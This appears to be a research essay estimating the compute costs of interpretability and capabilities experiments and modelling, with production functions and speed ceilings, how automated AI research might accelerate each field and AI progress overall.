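# Compute costs of interpretability and capabilities experiments, and what they imply for automated AI research

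## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Interpretability research is the study of how trained AI models work inside. Capabilities research is the effort to make models more capable, or cheaper to train and run. Both require cognitive labor (thinking, coding and analysis) and experiment compute (the computing power used to run experiments). For most of the history of AI, people did all of the cognitive labor, but AI systems now do a growing share. If they come to do nearly all of it, a laboratory could have far more ideas and working code than its chips can test, and experiment compute would become the main limit on progress.

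That limit may not affect every field equally. Capabilities researchers mostly test an idea by training a model with it and measuring the result. Interpretability researchers often take a finished model, run it on some text and study the numbers it computes internally. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so automation might speed up interpretability research more than capabilities research. Whether it would, and by how much, depends largely on how much compute each field's experiments take.

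### What it costs to run a model and to train one

A language model is a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, or weights, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the model on an input. The model converts the tokens into lists of numbers, each layer transforms those lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the intermediate numbers computed during a forward pass. They exist only while the model processes an input, so researchers who want to study them must run the model and save them.

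Engineers count this work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. In a forward pass, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

A training run changes the parameters. After each forward pass, the computer compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, then works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each parameter would alter the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs two calculations, each about the size of the forward one. One is for the layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error back to the previous layer. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. The 2 and 6 FLOP figures are approximations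 that leave out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, only the parameters in use count.

Training a small model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion, or 1.2e20 FLOP (the "e20" means "times ten to the 20th power"). Running the trained model on 1 million tokens to save its activations takes 2 × 1 billion × 1 million, or 2e15 FLOP. Training takes 60,000 times as much compute. A factor of 3 comes from using 6 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 2, and a factor of 20,000 comes from the number of tokens. An interpretability project that had to run the model over billions of tokens would therefore lose most of its compute advantage, even if it trained nothing.

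Laboratories buy and rent chips, so it is useful to convert FLOP into chip-hours. The H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 9.9e14 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real programs reach only part of that peak because the chip spends time waiting for data, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run training job. At 40% utilization, one H100-hour is about 1.4e18 FLOP. Training the small model therefore takes about 86 H100-hours, and saving its activations takes about five seconds on one H100.

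Commercial models are at the other end of the scale. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has said that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 1e26 FLOP, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. That is about 71 million H100-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips. Another user in the thread pointed out that the statement allows for the largest models to have used more.

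### What automated researchers could do by late 2026

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes a hypothesis, writes the code, launches the experiment, reads the result and decides what to try next. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, describes an example. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share a method closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 per agent-hour. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale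 models.

A bill like that can include both experiment compute and researcher inference compute, which is the computing power used to run the AI researchers. Anthropic gives only the total. The distinction matters because AI researchers may be expensive to run even in a field where experiments are very cheap.

Choosing what to work on remained the weaker skill. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions because the human researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On 127 other moments, where the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

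In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader set of measurements, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and where the compute goes. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, describes the method for the first of these. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, devised by the research institute Epoch AI. By this estimate, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator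 in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

The 26% is one company's figure, graded by that company's own model, and it describes who does the work rather than how fast the work progresses. The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. It also reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from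 other laboratories are included. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup of the labor behind it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's figure. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, so if the extra progress came from algorithms alone, they must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiment compute. If the two matter about equally, labor must have sped up by a factor of four to nine, and because easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, Cotra guesses that the factor is now around ten. These numbers are rough and assume that labor and compute matter about equally, but if they are close to right, a tenfold increase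 in labor is already speeding up capabilities research at Anthropic by much less than tenfold.

### The argument and where it could fail

The case for expecting interpretability to pull ahead consists of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Cognitive labor for AI research becomes abundant.
2. Experiment compute does not.
3. Capabilities experiments need training runs.
4. Many interpretability experiments do not.
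5. So, once AI systems do the research, interpretability speeds up more than capabilities research.

Evidence from 2026 supports premise 1 as a trend. According to Anthropic, running an experiment now takes very little human time but still uses compute. Some of that compute goes to running the AI researchers themselves. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's estimate that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its research compute in one week of July. The supply of AI labor is therefore limited by the chips available to run it. Counting researcher inference compute tests this premise, and it could disadvantage interpretability in particular, because a field whose experiments need little compute may spend a larger share of its compute on researcher inference.

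Premise 2 has to mean that experiment compute grows more slowly than AI labor, not that it stays fixed. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July through September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth in compute also complicates the reading of METR's result. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more experiment compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute used to test ideas. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling at Anthropic is little evidence of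 what happens when labor grows and experiment compute does not.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check how METR treated compute. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Labor can also get more experiments out of the same compute. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The company warns against reading this as a gain in real training runs, but faster code does reduce the compute each experiment needs. A formula that combines labor and compute can be used to test how much scarce compute matters, including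 whether it sets a speed ceiling, which is the fastest pace a field can reach with unlimited labor.

We can test premise 3 by estimating how much compute typical capabilities experiments use. Nobody tests every idea with a 1e26 FLOP training run, so the estimate depends on how small a run can be and still give a trustworthy result. Some capabilities work, such as finding better ways to prompt a finished model, needs no training.

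People have already disputed premise 4. In a 2025 comment on a post by Michael Dickens, Josh You suggested that much safety research is not compute-intensive. Another commenter gave interpretability as a counterexample, citing Anthropic researchers who were looking for features in a model. Features are patterns in a model's activations that stand for particular concepts. The researchers had written that finding all of them would take much more compute than training the model had. The commenter added that safety researchers would probably find many other expensive experiments worth running if compute were cheap for them.

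You's suggestion concerns the experiments that safety researchers run, and the objection concerns those they would run if they had enough compute, so both can be true. Anthropic's figures do not settle the matter. EconoTimes reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's research compute in the same July week. According to IT之家, the company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so the share is a poor guide to the overall effort. A small share could mean that safety experiments need little compute, or that safety researchers have gone without the ones that need a lot. Safety research is also a wider category than interpretability, and includes the agents' $18,000 project on weak supervisors.

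Three comparisons of compute use test premise 4. Experiments on a fixed model use the least compute because they need little beyond forward passes. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that represents a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary, takes more. Other interpretability experiments train or retrain a language model, and the same rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token applies to them as to capabilities experiments.

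The conclusion, step 5, does not follow from the four premises alone, because a price difference of 60,000 to 1 does not make research 60,000 times faster. An estimate of the difference in speedup has to put the prices into the formula for labor and compute, then allow for limits unrelated to chips. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

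## How to turn a compute bottleneck into a limit on research speed

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs, each of which can partly replace the other. They call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function and usually apply it to machines and workers. For AI research, the inputs are experiment compute, K, and cognitive labor, L, and the output is the speed of research, Y:

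Y = [a K^r + (1 − a) L^r]^(1/r)

K, L and Y are all multiples of today's levels. When K and L are both 1, the bracket equals a + (1 − a) = 1, so Y is also 1. For a laboratory with a hundred times today's cognitive labor and the same chips, L = 100 and K = 1, and the formula gives its research speed relative to today's.

The compute share, a, is the fraction of research spending that goes to experiment compute. It also measures how much extra compute speeds up research. Near today's mix of compute and labor, 1% more compute (K) raises research speed (Y) by about a times 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two are equal. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research money on compute and 40% on labor. Buying 1% more compute then costs 0.6% of the budget, and buying 1% more labor costs 0.4%. If the laboratory has chosen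 its mix well, the last dollar spent on compute buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on labor, so 1% more compute must add 1.5 times as much speed as 1% more labor. Raising both by 1% raises speed by 1%, so compute contributes 0.6% and labor 0.4%.

The number r describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing laboratory raises its ratio of compute to labor when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. If the elasticity is above 1 (r above 0), the inputs are substitutes, and enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1 (r below 0), they are complements, and a shortage of compute eventually limits output no matter how much labor is added. If it is exactly 1 (r = 0), the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a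 × L^(1 − a).

### Deriving the speed ceiling

Keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. When r is negative, L^r is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks toward zero and the labor term drops out of the bracket. Only a remains, and the speed approaches

Y = a^(1/r)

If a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, the exponent 1/r is −2.5 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times the field's speed today, no matter how many AI researchers are added. If r = −0.2, the exponent is −5 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's speed. If r is zero or positive, there is no ceiling.

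The formula also gives research speed for any finite increase in labor, which matters more in practice because nobody will have unlimited labor. The table holds compute at today's level and sets a at 0.5.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Speed with 10 times the labor | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
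| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

With ten times the labor, every value of r from −0.4 to 0 gives a speed between 2.4 and 3.2. Cotra guessed that labor at Anthropic had already sped up about tenfold, and METR estimated the resulting pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one. That range is too wide to show whether speed has a ceiling of 6 or no ceiling. The speeds for different values of r differ clearly only with a hundred times the labor or more, so researchers have to determine r another way or wait until labor has grown that much.

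The ceiling limits research effort, and progress may fall short of it. New ideas tend to become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones, so if effort stayed at 6 times today's level, the field's rate of improvement would decline over time.

### The dispute between Epoch and Davidson

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett applied this reasoning to AI research in 2025, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued against the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI systems on a fixed stock of chips improve their own algorithms, use the gains to run more copies of themselves, and then improve the algorithms faster still. If research needs both thinking and experiments, they argued, this process lasts only until experiments run short. To gauge the strength of the bottleneck, they used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate that the elasticity of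 substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing was 0.7, which makes r about −0.4. At that value, Erdil and Barnett expected the acceleration to fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

They acknowledged that the evidence was thin and that they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, but they offered two supporting observations. Among the software fields they studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each around three to four times a year. That suggests experiments matter, although it doesn't show whether thinking could replace them. They also noted that decades of better programming tools had automated much of the coding in research without dramatically accelerating science. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled makes this second observation less persuasive for AI research than it was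 in 2025.

Tom Davidson replied in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. He accepts the formula as a starting point but disputes the value of r. Economic estimates of r run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which at a = 0.5 means ceilings from about 2 to 100. Most come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to AI research means extrapolating across many factors of ten, where nobody has tested the curve. Estimates that cover longer periods also find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize production around a plentiful input, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days.

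Davidson's more important objection is that manufacturing data show what happens when a factory adds workers, while AI progress would also make the workers smarter and faster. In a survey the note cites, eight AI researchers compared a workforce in which every researcher is as good as the company's median employee with one in which every researcher is as good as its top employee. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast with the second. At r = −0.4, progress can't exceed 5.7 times today's speed, however many researchers there are and however good they are. The two numbers have different baselines, since today's staff already include people better than the median, and eight people's guesses are weak evidence. Still, if differences among human researchers can matter that much, such a low ceiling is less plausible for researchers who are far better than humans.

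*TasteVal* (October 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models choose experiments, gives this objection some empirical support. A model gets a machine-learning task and 40 hours on one H100, proposes experiments for a second AI system to carry out, and submits its best solution. The score is a compute multiplier, which is the compute human experts needed to reach the same result divided by the compute the model used. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.07, so experts could match it with 7% of its compute. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier had been doubling every three months since December 2025.

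In the production function, a multiplier like this scales K. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from 2.3 in effect has 2.3 times the compute, which raises the ceiling proportionally, from 32 to 74 at r = −0.2. Part of the gain comes from predicting results instead of running the experiments. *TasteVal* also asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments, and the best closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the limit set by random variation.

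It is unclear how far this carries over to a frontier laboratory. Each task fits on one chip and comes with a fast, reliable score. When the testers withheld the scoring function on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. None of the 540 submissions that the testers classified contained a structural component new to the literature. So far the models have mostly become better at tuning and combining known methods.

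Davidson also argues that researchers need compute only to run experiments, so better algorithms can substitute for more chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of model capability, so K in effect grows even though it was supposed to stay fixed. One objection is that the experiments that matter may be close in size to the largest training runs, and so grow along with the frontier. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller runs, and that for a decade the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute without slowing algorithmic progress.

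Davidson's final range for r comes from a different argument, based on judgment. Davidson considered what unlimited researchers could do with today's chips, such as shrinking experiments, stopping failed ones early, speeding up every layer of the software and finding better ideas, and discussed it with people in the field. Davidson found it implausible that research could speed up by at most a factor of less than 10, and somewhat implausible that the limit was below 30. Solving the formula for r then gives a range of −0.2 to 0. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software improvements alone will at some point deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a single year.

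The ceiling depends on the compute share, a, as much as on r. Davidson sets a at 0.5 throughout and treats it as the less important parameter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put it higher. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% when the calculation counts only research staff and includes their equity and a wider set of research costs. With a at two-thirds, near the middle of that range, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 at r = −0.2, and from 5.7 to 2.8 at r = −0.4. Someone who finds a ceiling below 30 implausible would then have to believe that r is no lower than about −0.12.

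Davidson also treats the range from −0.2 to 0 as making little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. The difference is small when labor has grown tenfold, but at a thousandfold research is already 10 times as fast with −0.2 and 32 times as fast with 0.

### Estimating r from what laboratories buy

We wouldn't need to borrow r from manufacturing if we could estimate it from AI companies' own spending. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. For each, they estimated headcount, average pay, the rental price of compute and the amount of research compute. The elasticity measures how much a company changes its mix of compute and researchers when their relative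 price changes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, so they looked at how far each company shifted its mix toward compute in response.

The calculation has two versions. In the raw-compute version, the inputs to research are labor and FLOP. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, which makes r about 0.6, so compute and labor would be strong substitutes and research speed would have no ceiling. In the frontier-experiments version, the inputs are labor and the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make labor and experiments perfect complements. In the formula, r then goes to minus infinity, 1/r goes to zero, and the ceiling a^(1/r) becomes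 1, which means that research could go no faster than it does today, however many AI researchers were added.

The same spending supports opposite answers about whether compute can replace labor, because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages while the price of a frontier experiment rose. As FLOP became cheaper, companies devoted a larger share of their money to compute, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace some of a more expensive one. But frontier models grew so much that each frontier experiment became more expensive, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as if they could not do without them.

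The raw-compute version is somewhat doubtful because adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation lowered the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to −0.10. If that version were right, the estimate should have stayed about the same. The frontier-experiments version has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments a company can run is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes that number constant and leaves headcount as the only quantity that can respond to prices. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

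Most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks show the same split between the two estimates. Dropping 2024, when AI may have begun to help with research, gives elasticities of 2.64 and −0.13. Using only DeepMind, where the pay data are best, gives 2.30 and −0.01. The exception, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it, is that the raw-compute elasticity fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute costs differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that compute and labor are complements. An elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to an r of about −0.12, which is inside Davidson's range.

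So the data do not settle r, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The exercise does establish that r depends on what counts as an experiment. The bottleneck is weak if small runs give trustworthy results, because K is then closer to raw compute, but it may be severe if only near-frontier runs do. The compute needed for a useful experiment is therefore relevant to the argument over r, as well as a way to measure a.

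Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical analysis of the same records will not help much. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

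### When faster research also improves the researchers

The ceiling describes what happens when labor grows for outside reasons, but in AI research labor grows partly because the research succeeds. Whitfill and Wu model the number of AI researchers as algorithmic efficiency times the compute available to run them, divided by the compute each one needs, so better algorithms add researchers without adding chips. If compute and labor are complements, the ceiling still limits research effort, and progress can explode only if new ideas become easier to find as the field advances. They think this is unlikely, because if ideas did become easier to find, human researchers alone would already have set off an explosion.

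Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which the loop sustains itself, meaning that AI capabilities keep accelerating even though the human workforce and the stock of chips stay the same. In this loop, more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds research effort. The researchers express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and multiply the three elasticities together. If the product exceeds 1, the loop sustains itself, because each 1% gain in capability leads to a further gain of more than 1%.

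Rough estimates exist for two of the links. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, so a given level of capability needs a third as much training compute as it did a year earlier. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, which puts the return to research effort at about 1. For the link from algorithms to capability, the measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale built from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points, an elasticity of 6.5 in these units. For the product of the three links to exceed 1, the remaining link, from capability back to research effort, must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

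The recent figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure an overestimate, and they add that a gain on human tasks overstates the gain in research as a whole, because labor is only one input. In the production function with a = 0.5 and r = −0.2, four times the labor makes research 1.9 times as fast, or about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return per point to be rising, so an average over all 16 points may understate the current return.

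Their model counts the compute that runs experiments separately from researcher inference compute. More capable models directly help a laboratory that has plenty of chips for experiments but few for AI researchers, because it is short of labor. They do little for a laboratory with the opposite shortage. If better models and more copies combine in a simple way, the link from capability to research effort equals the share of research spending that goes to researcher inference, times a factor for how much each point of capability is worth compared with running more copies. Existing estimates put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3, so inference would have to take between half and all of research spending to reach the 15% threshold. The factor is only a rough guide because it combines two studies that used different tasks and models. Still, the calculation suggests that the loop strengthens as spending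 shifts from experiments to AI researchers.

Nobody outside the companies knows how that spending is divided. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share that goes to researcher inference. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but the current share can't be calculated without the starting share. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took 12% of its research compute in one July week. This is closer to the figure they need, although it is a share of compute and not of all spending.

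Which compute a model counts can change its answer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only researcher inference compute and deliberately leaves out experiment compute. AI progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of its simulations. The 49% figure is an estimate of how far AI labor can replace human labor, assuming experiments never run short. A tight limit on experiments would lower it.

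Past growth in compute also makes the return to research hard to estimate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that software and compute improved together, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on larger training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. If many improvements are like this, a return of 1 measured while compute was tripling would fall below 1 if the stock of chips were fixed.

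### Giving each field its own numbers

All of these calculations use one a, one r and one K for AI research as a whole. The argument about interpretability requires separate values for each field, and differences in a, r and K each affect the result differently.

A lower compute share raises both the ceiling on research speed and the speed reached with a given increase in labor. If two fields have r = −0.2 and compute shares of 0.5 and 0.25, their ceilings are 32 and 1,024 times the starting speed. With a hundred times the labor, they reach 6 and 20 times the starting speed. The ceilings differ by a factor of 32, but these speeds differ by a factor of just over three. Comparing the fields by their ceilings alone would therefore greatly exaggerate the advantage of the one with the lower compute share.

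Estimating *a* from a field's budget is also riskier than estimating it from a whole company's. Using spending shares to measure the value of compute assumes that whoever pays has chosen the mix of spending freely. A research team inside a laboratory usually works with whatever compute management assigns. If that is far less than the team could use, one more chip-hour is worth more to it than the price, and its low spending on compute makes *a* look smaller than it is. The earlier disagreement about whether safety researchers run low-compute experiments by choice or by necessity is therefore a disagreement about how large *a* is.

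A strongly negative substitution parameter, r, can cancel the benefit of a low compute share. If a field spends only 10% of its money on experiments but cannot easily replace them, with r = −2, its ceiling is 0.1^(−0.5), or 3.2. That is lower than the ceiling of a field that spends half its money on compute and has r = −0.4. Cheap experiments leave room for growth until researchers have used up the cheap compute. Further growth then depends on whether they can replace experiments with reasoning. Fields may differ a great deal in r. It is close to zero where researchers can predict results, learn from small cases or switch to a method that needs less compute. Davidson expects a field to move toward whichever of its methods makes the best use of abundant labor, so a field with many different methods should have a higher r than a field with one.

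K measures a field's compute relative to today's level, so each field starts at 1, and a field that uses a tenth as much compute as another does not have a lower ceiling for that reason. Size matters because a small field needs less additional compute to grow by the same proportion. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of how governments might verify limits on AI development, assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides a laboratory's compute into the same uses and counts interpretability as part of safety research. With the 50% and 5% shares, moving five percentage points from capability to safety research would double both K and the ceiling for safety research, and reduce both by a tenth for capability research. How a laboratory divides its compute could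 therefore matter more than a modest difference in a or r.

How much a field can do with its K also depends on how the compute needed per experiment changes over time. If interpretability researchers want to study the newest models, and those models keep growing, the same number of FLOP allows fewer forward passes each year. Capabilities researchers face a similar problem if their test runs have to grow with frontier models.

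Finally, someone has to decide which work counts as part of a field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that the boundary can be too narrow, leaving out labor in neighboring fields that also drives progress, or too wide, including labor that does not. Counting compute raises the same problem. Interpretability researchers use coding agents, training software and finished models that capabilities researchers used enormous amounts of compute to develop. If interpretability keeps speeding up only because those tools keep improving, part of its progress depends on capabilities experiments, and a budget that lists only interpretability experiments understates the field's compute share.

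## How to price a capabilities experiment

The claim that capabilities research needs training runs comes mainly from work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. A researcher trying to improve pretraining might change the model's layers, the rule for updating its parameters or the mix of text. To test the change, the researcher trains one model with it and one without, then compares their loss, a measure of how badly each predicts text it has not seen.

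### Testing one change to pretraining

Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an account of a talk with the head of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes scaling research as a way to reduce uncertainty before spending the compute. In practice, researchers first try a change on very small models, repeat the comparison at several larger sizes, and extrapolate the trend. They then pay for a large run to check the extrapolation.

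The small runs usually include a sweep, which means training the same model many times with different settings. The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. A good change can look bad if the researcher tests it only at the learning rate that suited the old recipe.

The table shows the cost of a hypothetical but realistic project. Each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb. The sweep compares the old and new recipes at eight learning rates, with three random starting points for each. The intermediate sizes use three learning rates per recipe, and the confirming runs use one.

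| Step | Model and training text | Runs | H100-hours per run | H100-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 100 million parameters, 2 billion tokens | 48 | 0.9 | 41 |
| Intermediate sizes | 200 million parameters, 4 billion tokens | 6 | 3.4 | 21 |
| | 400 million parameters, 8 billion tokens | 6 | 14 | 82 |
| | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 6 | 86 | 514 |
| Confirmation | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 2 | 4,200 | 8,400 |

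The total is about 9,100 H100-hours, and the two confirming runs account for 93% of it. Compute rises steeply with model size because a larger model also trains on more text. By the 6 FLOP rule, training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP, so a model ten times as large takes a hundred times the compute.

Most ideas fail, and the compute estimate for a successful one should include the failures. Suppose one idea in ten survives the sweep, and one in ten of the survivors passes at the intermediate sizes. Finding one success then takes 4,100 H100-hours of sweeps, 6,200 of intermediate runs and 8,400 of confirmation, almost 19,000 in all. A researcher with perfect judgment would test only the idea that works and would save about half of that total, but would still need all 8,400 hours of confirmation.

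The size of the confirming runs largely determines how much of the project's cost is compute. At an assumed $3 per H100-hour, the compute for a single idea costs about $27,000. An Anthropic employee costs the company more than $100,000 a month, as Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. If one person works on the project for a month, compute is about 21% of the total cost. If the confirming runs instead take 1e24 FLOP each, or 1% of a 1e26 FLOP frontier run, compute costs $4.3 million, which is 98% of the total.

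### Whether small runs are enough

Small runs are a good guide when a change helps equally at every size. Researchers express the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old recipe needs more compute than the new one to reach the same loss. To see how it varies with size, they fit a curve to each recipe's results:

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute could remove, and b measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest. If the new recipe has its own values A′ and b′, setting the two losses equal gives a compute-equivalent gain of

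(A/A′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

When b and b′ are equal, the exponent of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every scale. When b′ is larger, the gain grows with compute. If b is 10% below b′, the gain rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. That growth is easy to miss over a narrow range of sizes, but it triples the gain over a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to study which past improvements depend on scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, tuning the learning rate for each design across sizes. Reversing four of the main changes made to the Transformer since 2017 barely affected b, so small runs would have measured the benefit of those changes well.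 Switching from LSTMs to Transformers did change b. The Transformer's gain was about 8 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one, and it extrapolates to about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and estimated a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360 times. Two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text, contributed a factor of about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6. The extrapolation is very long, since a 29-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1e17 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

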